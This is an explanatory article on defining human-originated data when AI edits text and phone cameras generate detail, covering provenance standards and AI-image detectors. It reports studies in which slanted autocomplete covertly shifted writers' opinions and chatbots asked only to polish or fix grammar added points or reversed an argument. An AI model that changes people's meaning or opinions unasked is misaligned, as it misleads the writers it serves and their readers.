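# Defining human-originated data when writing and imaging tools use AI

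## Why is it hard to say whether data came from a human?

Human-originated data is data whose content comes from a person or from a real scene that a device captured, such as a letter or a photograph of a street. Synthetic data is data whose content a computer model produced, whether someone requested it or a web crawler collected it unnoticed. The distinction matters to companies that train AI systems on text and images, lawmakers who want publishers to label machine-made material, and researchers who need to know what people can do unaided. It used to be easy to apply, but spellcheckers, autocomplete, chatbots and phone cameras now process a large share of ordinary writing and photography, so many items combine a person's work with a model's. It is still unsettled how much machine involvement, and of what kind, should change an item's label.

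### One essay and six tools

Suppose a student writes an essay arguing that a town should close its main street to cars, and the word processor changes "trafic" to "traffic". Interviewers in *Should AI Mimic People?* (2025) read participants a description of a spellchecker as software that finds misspelled words and replaces them with the ones the writer most likely intended. Almost nobody would say the essay is no longer the student's, even though the software chose a word by guessing what the student meant.

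A few lines later the student types "the council should" and the editor suggests "consider the needs of local businesses", which the student can accept with one keystroke. Google Docs offers such predictions alongside spelling and grammar corrections, and *Exploring EFL Secondary Students' AI-generated Text Editing While Composition Writing* (2025) groups all three as accepting a Google suggestion before separating them. The student might have typed the phrase anyway, but if local businesses had not come to mind until the suggestion appeared, the software supplied a small idea as well as six words. In *Reactive Writers* (2026), people who wrote with an opinionated assistant accepted only ideas they agreed with, but they could judge only the ideas it suggested. In the two experiments in *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, 2,582 people wrote about public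 questions while an autocomplete tool made slanted suggestions. Scientific American reported that their attitudes moved toward the slant and that they generally did not notice. The researchers deliberately slanted the suggestions, so ordinary autocomplete presumably has less effect. But completions are getting longer. In Neuroscience News' *AI Autocomplete Covertly Shifts Human Opinions*, the senior researcher, Mor Naaman, points out that Gmail now offers to write entire emails.

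The next step is a grammar tool, which proposes changes to whole sentences. The University of Birmingham's *Using Grammarly responsibly within your academic work* lets students accept corrections to spelling, punctuation and basic grammar but not changes to tone, flow or structure, whether a person or a program makes them. The rule is hard to apply because the guide also permits a tool to cut surplus words and to replace "At the present time" with "Currently", and a student who accepts forty such changes ends up with an essay in a different style.

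If a student writes an essay in Portuguese and puts it through a translation program, the program chooses every English word, but the argument and its order still come from the student. One professor in *How Physics Professors Use and Frame Generative AI Tools* (2025) asked what the difference was between pasting the output of Google Translate into a dissertation and getting the same help from a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots. Researchers haven't settled the question either. *Detecting AI-Generated Text* (Fraser, Dawkins and Kiritchenko, 2024) reports that some researchers count machine translation as AI-generated text, and it places "polishing" on the border between two of its own categories.

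Polishing means giving a finished draft to a chatbot and asking for better grammar and flow. With care, this can produce the same kinds of changes as a grammar tool, only more of them. But Saha, Juneja and colleagues (2026), in *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable*, had language models polish peer reviews (scientists' reports on each other's papers) from 2013 to 2017, and found that the models sometimes added technical points the reviewer had never made. Three features of the request led to this: attaching the paper under review, leaving out an instruction to preserve the content, and setting a word limit longer than the draft. A reviewer who types "improve this" and skims the result may not know that the model has added anything.

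At the far end, the student jots down a few points and lets the chatbot write the essay. Saha and colleagues also tested this case, and key points averaging 163 words grew into reviews averaging 679. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) measured how such drafting changes readers' view of a writer. Some 1,500 British adults wrote short opinion pieces on political proposals. A model then wrote its own version of each piece from the writer's numerical rating of the proposal, bullet points or finished paragraph. Writers could edit the result but did so only 23% of the time. Other people rated both versions blind on twenty traits, such as clarity and confidence, using scales from 0 to 100. The average gap between the versions was 10.5 points when the model started from a bare rating, 10.2 from bullet points,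 6.0 when it had to "improve" a full paragraph and 4.8 when it had to "rewrite" one. The drop between bullet points and full paragraph is the closest thing to a natural step in the whole sequence and a fair argument for treating drafting and editing differently, although the lowest figure is still nearly half the highest.

In *Delegating Before Learning*, Ren and Cho (2026) interviewed students about their use of AI for email. The students described five roles for the software: corrector, polisher, composer, advisor and deliberator. Somewhere in that progression, students go from having the software check their text to checking the text it produces, but Ren and Cho do not say where. In common use, a text is "AI-edited" if a person produced it and a model then changed it, and "AI-generated" if a model produced the content. "AI-assisted" is a looser term for any work of a person's in which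 a model took some part. Many uses fall in the disputed middle. In *AI in the Enterprise*, Counts, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that almost a quarter of the use of Microsoft's workplace chatbot went to editing text. In a large study of ChatGPT, as summarised by United Nations University, two-thirds of writing requests were for changes to the user's own text.

### Why sorting the tools does not settle it

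Classifying data by the type of software used on it does not work for text because of how language models write. Under such a rule, an item would stay human if it was processed with corrective software, which only fixes, merges or ranks what is already there. It would become synthetic if it was processed with generative AI, meaning a model that produces new text, pixels or sound.

A language model is a program that predicts the next word of a text, or often the next fragment of a word, from the text before it. Developers train it on a body of examples called training data, which for large models is an enormous quantity of text, much of it from the web. During training, the program predicts each next word, compares its prediction with the actual word, and adjusts its internal numbers slightly to make that word more probable in that place. When the trained program writes, it gives each possible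 next word a probability. Given "The council should close the main street to", it might assign 45% to "cars", 30% to "traffic" and tiny probabilities to thousands of other words. Always choosing the most probable word produces repetitive prose, as Fraser and colleagues explain, so systems usually draw at random among the more probable candidates. The program adds the chosen word to the text and predicts the one after it. Chatbots are trained further to follow instructions, but they produce their answers in the same way.

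Developers care whether data came from a human partly because training on a lot of model-written text may reduce the quality or variety of later models' output, a worry known as model collapse. Model-written text consists largely of words that a model already found likely.

The line between correcting and generating text is blurred because a chatbot normally corrects a text by generating it again. When asked to fix the commas in an essay, it generates the whole essay again. Most of the words come out unchanged because, after that request, the original word is the most probable one, but nothing in the procedure guarantees an exact copy. Some products also now do both jobs. Carleton College's *Plagiarism and Artificial Intelligence* points out that Grammarly, once just a proofreader, can now generate text of essay length. A product's name therefore gives little clue to what it did to a particular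 text.

### Process, contribution and effect

A definition of human-originated data can test three things. A process test checks which tools were used on the item. A contribution test checks who supplied its words or ideas. An effect test checks whether the machine's work changed what the item means or, for a photograph, what it shows.

It can be hard to say whether a text came from a human when a person wrote it and an AI edited it, because even a grammar edit can change the meaning. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) had three language models revise essays about self-driving cars that 86 university students had written in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. The models were given various instructions, one of which was to fix surface errors and leave the content alone. One student had concluded that the perks "do not outweigh the persistent cons" and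 that perhaps America was not ready. After a Claude Haiku model edited the essay for grammar, the conclusion was that the drawbacks "do not outweigh the benefits" and that America is not ready until it can introduce the cars efficiently.

Whether this passage came from a human depends on whether we judge it by process, contribution or effect. The process was a grammar correction, which is on the University of Birmingham's permitted list. The contribution is still mostly the student's, since 27 of the 47 words in the edited version appear in the original in the same order. But the effect was to change the argument, because the student thought the disadvantages outweighed the advantages and the edit reversed that judgment.

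Abdulhai and colleagues chose this example to display, and the models were small ones that better systems have since surpassed. The prompts also included an expert's comments on the draft, which may have led to some of the additions. But the comments cannot be the whole explanation, because the models changed the emotional wording even more without them.

When a model translates a person's writing well, it produces all of the text but keeps the meaning. The process test then counts heavily against human origin, while the contribution test gives a mixed result, because the words are the model's and the ideas are the author's. *Measuring Human Involvement in AI-Generated Text* (2025) estimates the percentage of human involvement in an essay that a model generated from a test taker's ideas, and marks the words the test taker supplied. Xexéo (2026), in *A Faceted Proposal for Transparent Attribution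 of AI-Assisted Text Production*, argues against any single scale, since an AI can help with a text's concepts without writing any of its sentences.

Judging data by process alone classes too much of it as AI-generated. Cable, in *AI-generated content, trust and authorship*, lists the ten steps that took a blog article from a handwritten notebook to its final form. A chatbot took part in seven of them. It transcribed the handwriting, proposed copy-edits that Cable approved one at a time, and criticised the logic. The wording stayed Cable's apart from those edits and an occasional sentence. A list of the tools used would not distinguish this article from one that a chatbot wrote outright.

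The effect test is also difficult to apply because the result depends on whose reading counts. Writers in the study by Röttger and colleagues preferred the model's paragraph to their own in 63% of cases, and in about half of those, one reason they gave was that it better reflected their opinion. But readers saw the same writers as more extreme, by an average of 4.5 points out of 100. The meaning therefore survived or even improved if the writer is the judge, but shifted if the reader is.

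### The unit and the purpose

Any of these tests also needs a unit, which could be the word, the passage, the document or the whole dataset. Suppose a collection has 1,000 articles of ten equal paragraphs, and in each article a chatbot wrote one paragraph and the author wrote the other nine. Labeling by paragraph makes a tenth of the collection synthetic. Labeling by article makes all of it synthetic if any generated passage counts, but none of it if the threshold (the amount or kind of AI involvement at which the label changes) is one half.

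Organisers of the position-paper track at NeurIPS 2026, a large AI conference, rejected 178 submissions (18.4%) based on how many short passages in each an AI-text detector had flagged. Saha and colleagues caution that the error rate for a whole paper may be higher or lower than the rate for one passage, since an author's style may trigger the detector repeatedly.

Whether data counts as human-originated depends on its purpose at least as much as on the unit being judged. A machine-translated essay is a doubtful sample of English prose for training a language model, where the statistical patterns of the words matter a great deal, even if every thought in it is the author's. Researchers running an opinion survey could accept the same essay, but might worry more about autocomplete, which can change what people think while they answer. A language examiner would reject the translation, and the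 University of Birmingham forbids students to translate work into or from a language on which it is assessing them. Labelling laws focus more on whether an audience might be misled, and the European Union's code of practice on marking AI-generated content exempts some categories altogether. There is no reason to expect one definition to suit all these purposes.

### Eight test cases

Readers can check how any proposed rule classifies eight cases, five of text and three of photographs. The cases include photographs because phone software now combines, sharpens and sometimes generates parts of a picture.

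1. The spellchecked essay: a person writes an essay and accepts a spellchecker's corrections.
2. The autocomplete email: a person writes an email and accepts several phrases that the software suggests along the way.
3. The polished essay: a person writes a complete essay and a chatbot then revises its wording and flow.
4. The translated essay: a person writes an essay in their own language and a program translates it into another.
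5. The article from notes: a model drafts an article from a person's notes, and the person then edits the draft.
6. The night photo: a phone merges several exposures of a dark scene into one picture.
7. The 100x zoom photo: a phone magnifies a distant subject a hundredfold, and a model adds detail that the camera did not record.
8. The bystander photo: an AI tool removes a passer-by from a photograph and fills the gap with plausible background.

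## When does a phone photograph stop being a record of the scene?

Text is hard to classify by the tool used because a chatbot corrects an essay by writing it out again. Most phone camera software only combines measurements that the sensor made, so photographs seem easier to classify. But some steps now add content the sensor never measured, and on several current phones those steps run whenever the photographer zooms in far enough.

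### From shutter press to saved file

Phone lenses and sensors are small and collect little light, so a single exposure of a dim scene has a lot of noise, or random error in the brightness each pixel records. Phones usually reduce this noise with computational photography, which uses software to make a picture from several exposures or sensors. The phone takes a burst of frames around the moment of the shutter press, and software shifts them so that the same street lamp falls on the same pixel in each, then merges them. If a pixel's true brightness is 20 and four frames read 14, 25, 22 and 19, their average is 20, although no single frame was right. Averaging nine frames cuts random noise to about a third, because averaging divides the noise by the square root of the number of frames.

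High dynamic range processing extends the idea to scenes with deep shadows and a bright sky. The software takes the sky from frames dark enough to hold its detail, and the shadows from brighter ones. Zoom can also work this way. Google's *How Pixel's AI Zoom Delivers Clear Photos From Far Away* describes how the natural shake of the photographer's hand makes each frame sample the scene at slightly different points, so a burst holds more detail than any one frame. Pixel phones merge these bursts for zoom of up to 30x. These methods blend captured data without adding made-up detail, as Android Authority's *The Pixel 10 Pro's 100x zoom* (2025) points out.

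Merging can still produce a scene that never existed. According to Google's *10 things to know about the camera on Pixel 10*, Auto Best Take analyses up to 150 frames of a group photo to find one in which everybody looks good. If it finds none, it blends several frames into one. Every face was in front of the lens, but the group may never have looked like that at any one instant.

After the merge, the phone corrects colour, reduces noise and sharpens the image, and recent phones use neural networks for part of this work. How likely a network is to invent detail depends a good deal on how engineers train it. If they score it by how far each pixel is from the true picture, its best average score for a smudge that might be an "i" or an "l" comes from a blend of the two, so its pictures are faithful but soft. If they score it partly on whether the output looks like a real, sharp photograph, a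 crisp letter scores better than a blur even when it is the wrong letter. In *Addressing Image Authenticity When Cameras Use Generative AI*, Masud, Punnappurath and colleagues (2026), from Samsung and the University of Toronto, call the invented content hallucination. They consider most of it harmless, such as firmer edges and extra texture, but worry that it can change what a picture means in long zoom and night photography.

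### Detail drawn by a diffusion model

Google's Pixel 10 Pro, which went on sale in 2025, was the first Pixel with a diffusion model in its camera. Developers train such a model by adding random noise to photographs in stages until nothing recognisable is left, and teaching a network to remove the noise. The trained network can start from pure noise and produce a picture of something that never existed. The camera instead starts it from a blurry crop of the real scene, so the output should keep the crop's shapes and colours while the model adds texture typical of similar subjects. Diffusion models usually refine a picture over many steps, but Google's uses one step and runs on the phone within seconds.

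The Pixel 10 Pro's longest lens magnifies five times, so a 100x picture comes from a crop one twentieth as wide and high as the sensor, or a four-hundredth of its area. *The Pixel 11 series* (Boone and Rathi, 2026) lists a 48-megapixel sensor for the telephoto camera of the phone's 2026 successor. On a sensor of that kind, the crop has about 120,000 pixels, while a normal phone picture has around 12 million. Merging a burst recovers some of the shortfall but nowhere near all of it, and the model has to supply the rest.

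According to Google's *See Pixel 10 Pro's new zoom tech in action*, the phone's zoom model "fills in the rest of the missing information" and extrapolates details that the sensor could not capture. The Pixel 11 Pro extends the zoom range to 120x. It merges bursts up to 30x, and past 30x it uses generative AI to rebuild the image with what Google describes as "new, detail-rich pixels". The phone therefore switches from combining measurements to producing content at a fairly exact point, although photographers don't have to know where that point is.

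Kellen (2026) reports in *Pixel 11 Pro Owners Are Roasting Its AI Pro Zoom Feature* that after a partial lunar eclipse in August 2026, Pixel 11 Pro owners posted strikingly crisp pictures of the moon online as proof of how good their cameras were, and other users mocked them. Many of the owners did not know that AI had altered their pictures. One user put a raw and a processed picture of the eclipse, taken with the older Pixel 10 Pro, side by side, and the difference was large.

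How closely the added detail matches the scene depends on how much the sensor captured. In *The Pixel 11 Pro's 120x zoom is ridiculous*, Bhutani (2026) tested the zoom for a week on buildings, signs and household objects in Delhi. In daylight, the lettering on a distant stone building came out readable and correct, but the building's window panes acquired a faint pattern that was absent when Bhutani walked up to them. In a dim room, the text on a small can became gibberish. Android Authority demonstrated the same weakness in 2025 by running a diffusion upscaler on a low-resolution picture of a face. Eight runs with identical settings produced eight slightly different people. Google turns off or alters the diffusion step when the camera detects a person. The Pixel 10 Pro also saves the unprocessed photo beside the enhanced one and records the AI processing in the file's metadata.

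OPPO's Find X8 and the OnePlus 13 also fill in missing detail at extreme distances, using a system called AI Telescope Zoom, according to Android Authority. Samsung's *Galaxy S26 Series* credits the S26 Ultra's 100x zoom to "AI-driven zoom processing", which could cover both merging frames and generating detail. Apple has mostly limited its generative tools to editing after the photo is taken. Apple (2026) describes a new computational imaging pipeline in the iPhone 18 Pro, which also lets users extend, reframe or clean up a photo after taking it.

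### Does "real" need a new definition?

Research on telling real pictures from fake ones has mostly defined an image as fake if an algorithm generated or altered it and real if a camera recorded it. Keuper and Keuper (2025) argue in *Deepfakes* that this definition no longer works. Over 90% of photographs now come from phones, and phones compute their pictures, often with networks closely related to image generators, so the definition taken literally would make nearly every new photograph fake.

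They first support the argument with a survey of fifteen collections used to train and test image detectors, programs that estimate from a picture alone whether AI was involved. Eight of the collections take real pictures from ImageNet, which dates from 2009, and seven from LSUN, which dates from 2015. The developers keep adding fakes from new generators, but the real photographs are still a decade old. Real images also tend to be compressed and fakes uncompressed, so a detector can score well by detecting compression. The newest large web collection does not help much, because its iPhone photos are seven or eight years old on average.

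As further evidence, they ran six detectors on 1,000 iPhone photos from that web collection and on a few dozen pictures they took themselves with an iPhone 13 mini and an iPhone 15 Pro. On the web photos, five detectors recognised real images about as well as on a standard benchmark, or better. The sixth classified them all as fake. On the new pictures, three detectors did clearly worse. One of these, Fusing, had correctly classified 98% of the benchmark's real photos as real, but none of those from the iPhone 15 Pro.

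Keuper and Keuper present this as a proof of concept, and it can hardly be more than that. To isolate the effect of processing, they photographed the same scenes in good and poor light, because poor light triggers more of it. They highlight one detector whose success rate fell from 100% in good light to 50% in poor light, but of the other five, two did better in poor light and three did not change. The test used only a few dozen photos, spread over two phones and two kinds of lighting, so each percentage is based on perhaps a dozen. Keuper and Keuper also describe the files as RAW, which normally means sensor data from before most of the phone's processing, so it is unclear how much merging the test pictures contained.

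The argument about definitions does not depend on the experiment. Keuper and Keuper want "fake" to depend on meaning, and they suggest either calling an image fake if someone altered it with harmful intent, or having researchers agree on a list of enhancements that don't change an image's meaning. Intent would be a poor basis for sorting a dataset because, as they concede, nobody can tell it from a picture. The list is more promising, and it applies the effect test from the previous section to cameras, but they admit that they cannot yet suggest even vaguely what should be on it. They also acknowledge that detection may be the wrong approach and that signed records of an image's history might work better.

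### A million phone photos

Von Stryk and Janis Keuper (2026) then ran the experiment on a much larger scale in *LAION-Mobile*. They started with a public web collection, kept images whose metadata named one of 36 phone makers, and removed about 100,000 screenshots, drawings, scans and similar images. That left 935,399 photographs. They ran eleven detectors on 9,115 of these and a twelfth, DIRE, on only 738 because it is slow.

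A detector scores each picture and counts it as fake if the score is above a chosen threshold. Von Stryk and Keuper set the threshold where the detector misses fakes as often as it flags real photos, on a test set that contains both. They did this twice for each detector, first with fakes from GANs, an older kind of image generator typical of 2019, and then with a 2026 mix of modern AI images. They applied both thresholds to the same phone photos. The ranking score in the table is the probability that a detector rates a random modern fake as more suspicious than a random real picture, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

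| Detector | Ranking score on modern fakes | Real phone photos flagged, threshold from older fakes | Real phone photos flagged, threshold from modern fakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| RIGID-DINOv3 | 0.624 | 97.7% | 63.3% |
| UnivFD | 0.600 | 0.2% | 39.1% |
| RIGID | 0.596 | 97.9% | 58.2% |
| AEROBLADE | 0.587 | 94.6% | 51.5% |
| CLIP-RB | 0.517 | 6.1% | 42.9% |
| IAPL | 0.505 | 2.1% | 89.3% |
| DIRE | 0.500 | 79.7% | 79.7% |
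| CNNDetection | 0.471 | 10.5% | 17.4% |
| Effort | 0.457 | 3.6% | 91.3% |
| Tiny-LaDeDa | 0.431 | 38.4% | 62.8% |
| NPR | 0.420 | 46.6% | 60.2% |
| AIDE | 0.417 | 44.6% | 83.1% |

Five detectors flag at most 11% of real photos under the older threshold but between 17% and 91% under the modern one. AEROBLADE and both versions of RIGID instead flag fewer real photos under the modern threshold, though still more than half. Changing the threshold cannot fix a detector that barely separates real photos from fakes. When false alarms are limited to 5% of real images, none of the twelve detectors catches more than 13.5% of modern fakes.

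These failures do not show that phone processing confuses the detectors. Von Stryk and Keuper compared photos from phones with heavy neural processing against photos from phones with none. If Keuper and Keuper were right, the heavily processed photos should have triggered more false alarms. They did so for only two detectors, while four showed the reverse and six showed no difference. A plausible reason for the reverse result is that neural noise reduction removes grain that some detectors mistake for a sign of synthesis.

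The comparison cannot settle the question for current phones because the dataset contains almost none of them. Of the 675,816 photos that von Stryk and Keuper could date by phone model, only 212 (0.03%) came from phones released in 2021 or later. The most common model is the iPhone 6. Every phone in the "heavy processing" group dates from 2018 to 2020, when neural processing mostly meant cleaning up merged frames, so the dataset provides almost no evidence about generative zoom. It also identifies phone photos by their metadata, and people can edit a picture without changing that metadata.

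In their dataset, Von Stryk and Keuper call an image real if a camera captured a physical scene, whatever processing the phone did, and fake only if a generative model synthesised its content. A night-mode photo is clearly real under this rule, and they name it as an example. A 100x zoom photo meets both definitions, because a camera captured a physical scene and a generative model synthesised much of what the viewer sees. They acknowledge that the boundary between captured and generated pixels becomes ambiguous on the newest phones.

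### Getting back to what the sensor saw

If the phone itself generates content, one remedy is to keep a way back to the earlier picture. Masud and colleagues propose doing this inside the photo file. While it processes a photo, the phone briefly holds the image from just before the generative step. Their method trains a very small network, at the moment of capture, to predict what that step changed:

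x̂ = y − Θ(p, Φ(y))

Here y is the finished photo and p is the position of a pixel. Φ is a pretrained network that summarises each pixel's surroundings. Θ is a smaller network that estimates how much the generative step changed the pixel's value, and the phone adjusts it for each photo. Subtracting this estimate from y gives x̂, the recovered picture. Together the networks take up 180 KB, which is small enough to fit in the file's metadata. Engineers train them only to match the true earlier image, not to produce realistic-looking images, which should keep the recovery from adding invented detail of its own.

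In examples from Masud and colleagues, a zoom model turned the letters "GQB" on a licence plate into "608". Another changed "mail" to "mall", and a face came out with a different gaze and different teeth. Low-light enhancement made a picture prettier, but a QR code in it no longer worked. The researchers picked some of these examples by hand, so the examples show what kind of error occurs but not how often.

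On low-light pictures, the recovery had roughly a twentieth of the squared error of a much larger network that worked without stored data, but the gain was small for ordinary zoom pictures. Saving the difference between the two pictures as a compressed image of the same size did far worse. The tests used public research images and a desktop graphics card, on which each photo took about three seconds, so the method's speed on a phone is unknown. The paper's "authentic" image is also only relatively authentic, since it is the picture after the phone has merged and cleaned the frames but before the last, generative step.

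Apple's version starts earlier, with the sensor cryptographically signing its data in an optional mode on the iPhone 18 Pro. Apple's servers then develop that data into a reference image that nobody can alter and that the owner can compare with the edited photo. The mode was not available in China at launch, and phones in the European Union could view reference images but not capture them. Software still develops the reference image, so the mode does not provide a photograph made without computation.

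### An enhanced video in court

Masud and colleagues raise the possibility of a driver facing evidence from a plate number that a camera made up. An American court had already ruled on a similar problem in *State of Washington v. Puloka* (2024), a murder case in King County. The defence offered a phone video of a shooting that had been sharpened with commercial AI software, and Judge Leroy McCullough excluded the enhanced version. Washington courts apply the Frye test, which admits a novel scientific technique only if the relevant experts generally accept it, and McCullough found that forensic video analysts did not accept this one. The software used opaque methods to show what a model predicted should be there, and the jury would have had to hear a trial within the trial about how it worked.

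The ruling rested on the fact that nobody could check the details in the video, not on proof that any of them was false. By that reasoning, a merged burst should pass because analysts can explain how averaging works, while generative zoom would have trouble. Federal rule-makers moved in a similar direction in August 2025, when they published for comment a draft Rule 707 that would hold machine-generated evidence offered without an expert witness to the reliability standard for expert testimony. It is less clear whether the rule would apply to enhanced video, because the draft covers output that would count as expert opinion if a person gave it.

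### The three photo cases

A content-level rule classifies a photo as synthetic if a model produced what it shows, while a processing-level rule does so if certain kinds of software changed its pixels. The classification under a processing-level rule therefore depends on which kinds of software the rule covers.

The night photo, merged from several exposures, stays human-originated under the content-level rule. A processing-level rule that counts any alteration by an algorithm labels it synthetic, along with almost everything else that phones produce, so the label is no use for sorting photos. A narrower processing rule that counts only generative models correctly labels the photo human-originated if the phone only merges frames. But a phone may also run a generative low-light enhancer after the merge, and the photographer cannot tell from the picture whether it did.

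Under both versions of the processing rule, the 100x zoom photo is synthetic. The content-level rule is harder to apply, because the sensor recorded a deer standing in a field, but the model largely generated the pattern of its coat. I would still call the photo synthetic, because people zoom in a hundredfold to see detail, and the camera did not capture that detail.

The bystander photo is synthetic under both processing rules too, since filling the gap requires a generative model or something close to one. Under the content-level rule, only the filled patch is synthetic, so if the passer-by occupied 3% of the frame, the other 97% is an ordinary photograph. Von Stryk and Keuper do not say how much of an image a model must synthesise before the whole counts as fake. By pixel count, this picture is far less artificial than the zoom photo, but only this one would mislead someone who wanted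 to know whether the street was empty.

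## What do Content Credentials say about AI involvement?

The bystander photo is hard to classify partly because nobody can tell from the finished picture which 3% a model filled in. The editing software could record this in a machine-readable form as it works. Content Credentials, an open standard for doing this, attach a signed record of provenance to a file, meaning where it came from and what people and software did to it. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) maintains the standard, which is now at version 2.4. Adobe, Arm, the BBC, Intel, Microsoft and the image-verification company Truepic founded the coalition in 2021, and according to C2PA, Google, OpenAI, Amazon and Meta joined its steering committee in 2024.

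### How software writes a record

Suppose a phone that supports the standard took the original of the bystander photo. As it takes the picture, the phone records a set of statements about it, called assertions in C2PA's technical specification, *Content Credentials*. They can include the camera model, a thumbnail and a list of actions. The first action must be either "created", for something new, or "opened", for something that already existed. An action can include a time, the name of the software and a digital source type, a code for how the media was made.

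The phone also computes a hash of the picture, a short string that a fixed formula derives from the file's data. Changing a single pixel gives a completely different hash. The phone then lists all the statements, with a hash for each, and signs the list with a secret key. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, but only the holder of the secret key could have made it. The statements, list and signature form a manifest, which the phone embeds in the image file.

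A week later, the owner opens the photo in an editor and has an AI tool remove the passer-by. The editor leaves the first manifest unchanged and adds a second. The new list of actions starts with "opened", which points back to the original photo, followed by "edited", which carries a code for generative AI. The editor can also record which part of the picture changed. C2PA's *Use of Content Credentials to identify synthetic and non-synthetic content* (2026) gives an example in which a model has removed a tree and the record includes the position of a rectangle 415 pixels wide and 390 high. Finally, the editor computes a new hash and signs again. Later software may delete some earlier statements, such as camera details, if it records the deletion, but the specification forbids deleting the actions or the hash.

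If someone repaints part of the picture in a program that ignores the standard, the picture no longer matches the stored hash. If someone rewrites the list of actions, the signature check fails. According to C2PA's *Content Credentials Deployment Guidance* (2026), a checking tool returns "valid" if nobody has tampered with the record or the content, and "trusted" if the signer is also on C2PA's list of approved signers. If someone removes the whole record, no check fails, and the tool reports that it found no Content Credentials.

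The signer is normally a device or a program. In version 2.0 of the specification (January 2024), C2PA set up a trust list for hardware and software and removed the fields that identified individual people. Anything a person types in goes into a separate list of "gathered" statements. The signature protects these from tampering, but C2PA does not attribute them to the signer. A trusted record can therefore establish that a genuine camera app took a photograph, but it is much weaker evidence that a person was holding the phone, or of who that person was.

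### The tool decides, not the size of the edit

C2PA takes most of its source codes from the IPTC, the press industry's technical standards body. The main ones in IPTC's *Digital Source Type* are these:

| IPTC name | When it applies | Generative AI? |
|---|---|---|
| Digital capture | A camera or recorder captured a real-life source | No |
| Multi-frame computational capture | A device merged several frames with signal processing or non-generative AI | No |
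| Human-edited media | People corrected or enhanced the item with non-generative tools | No |
| Algorithmically-altered media | An algorithm made changes, such as sharpening, that leave the main content alone | Not specified |
| Edited using Generative AI | A generative model corrected, enhanced or added to the item | Yes |
| Created using Generative AI | An AI model trained on captured content produced the item | Yes |
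| Composite of elements | Someone combined several elements | Possibly |
| Composite including generative AI elements | At least one of the combined elements is generative | Yes |

On 17 September 2024 the IPTC replaced two of the vocabulary's codes for human work with codes that require non-generative tools. "Minor human edits", whose example was a retouched magazine photo, became "human-edited media", which has no limit on the size of the edit. "Digital art", which covered work a person made with digital tools, became "digital creation".

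A retoucher who spends a day repainting a face by hand therefore produces human-edited media, while someone who removes a speck of dust with a generative fill tool produces media edited using generative AI. The main advantage of classifying edits by process is that software can do it automatically. An editing program can log which of its functions ran, but it can't judge whether removing a tree mattered to anyone. In *Media Integrity and Authentication*, a Microsoft report, Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that it is hard in practice to separate minor touch-ups from edits that change a picture's meaning. They would rather show viewers where the edits are and let them decide.

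The code "algorithmically-altered media" applies only if the algorithm does not change the main content. An image should not qualify if a sharpening program turns one licence plate number into another, as in the example from Masud and colleagues, but the program that assigns the code cannot detect the mistake. The vocabulary also leaves "generative" undefined, so a phone maker whose noise reduction runs on a neural network has some discretion over whether to count it as generative.

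Each code describes an action and not necessarily the whole file, which makes it harder to filter a dataset. In one of C2PA's own examples, an AI tool enhances an existing file and that action is coded "created using generative AI". In another, the AI edit that removed the tree is coded "edited using generative AI". A filter that rejects any file containing the "created" code would discard an enhanced photograph of a real street along with fully AI-generated pictures. A better filter would follow the chain back to the oldest manifest and read its first action. This fails if the first action is "opened" and the file had no earlier record, because the chain then starts in the middle of the item's history.

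### Labelling every photo

Many companies attach Content Credentials only to what their AI models produce, but Google's Pixel 10 was the first Pixel phone to attach them to every JPEG photo its camera app takes. According to IPTC, ordinary photos get the code for computational capture, and photos edited with the phone's AI tools get the code for generative editing.

Owners see simpler wording in Google Photos. According to Google, the app labels a default Pixel 10 photo "Media captured with a camera". If the owner erases something with Magic Eraser, the label becomes "Edited with AI tools". Cropping and rotating count as non-AI edits. If another company's app has recorded an edit without indicating whether AI was involved, the label is "May have been edited by AI tools".

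Under these rules, the night photo counts as human-originated if the phone only merged frames, but the bystander photo does not. The 100x zoom photo does not count either, because its metadata records the AI processing and the definition of computational capture excludes generative AI. This may surprise the owner, who took the photo without editing it.

If Auto Best Take blends the faces in a group photo without a generative model, the result fits the definition of computational capture. A viewer who wanted to know what happened might care more about the blended faces than about texture that a generative model invented on a distant wall.

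Google labels ordinary photographs because of the "implied truth effect". Lynch and Hanna (2025), in *How Pixel and Android are bringing a new level of trust*, write that when only synthetic content has a label, people wrongly conclude that everything without a label is free of AI. Google therefore wants to separate media that has verifiable proof of how it was made from media that doesn't.

The effect got its name from research on fake news. For a 2020 paper in *Management Science*, Gordon Pennycook and colleagues showed online participants news headlines, some with a warning that fact-checkers had disputed them. The warnings slightly reduced belief in those headlines, but they also made false headlines without a warning seem more accurate than they did to people who saw no warnings. A second experiment found the same pattern in which headlines people would consider sharing. When the researchers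 also marked some true headlines as verified, the effect disappeared and even reversed slightly, presumably because an unmarked headline could then be one that nobody had checked.

That last result supports Google's approach, since the capture label works like the "verified" mark. The evidence is indirect, though, because the participants judged whether headlines were true, not whether a machine had made a picture. Google Photos also recreates the original problem for pictures from other cameras. If a photo has no record, the app adds one when the owner saves an AI edit, but not when they save an ordinary crop. In a library of such photos, only the AI-edited ones would be labelled.

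### Meta's "Made with AI" label

In May 2024 Meta began labeling pictures on Facebook, Instagram and Threads "Made with AI" when the file contained industry-standard signals of AI use or the person posting disclosed it. Photographers soon complained that the label appeared on real photographs they had only retouched, for instance by removing a small blemish with a generative tool. The signal was accurate, since a generative model had changed some pixels, but most people would take "Made with AI" to mean that a model had made the whole picture.

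In July Meta changed the wording to "AI info" and acknowledged that minor changes with retouching tools had triggered the old label. In September it moved the label into the post's menu for pictures that AI had only edited, but kept it in plain view for pictures that AI had generated. *Adobe Content Credentials check-in* (2024) lists Content Credentials among the signals that Meta uses for the newer label. Meta thus reintroduced a distinction between editing and generating in how it displayed the label, in the same month that the IPTC removed the distinction between minor and major human edits from its vocabulary.

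Young and colleagues describe how an attacker could also exploit this problem by making a trivial change to an authentic photograph with a generative tool and posting the result. A checking tool that reports only "AI-generated or modified" would then discredit a real event. They propose showing a thumbnail of the original and marking the edited region, so that viewers can see the change was trivial. That works only if platforms keep the detailed record and people look at it.

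### Records for writing

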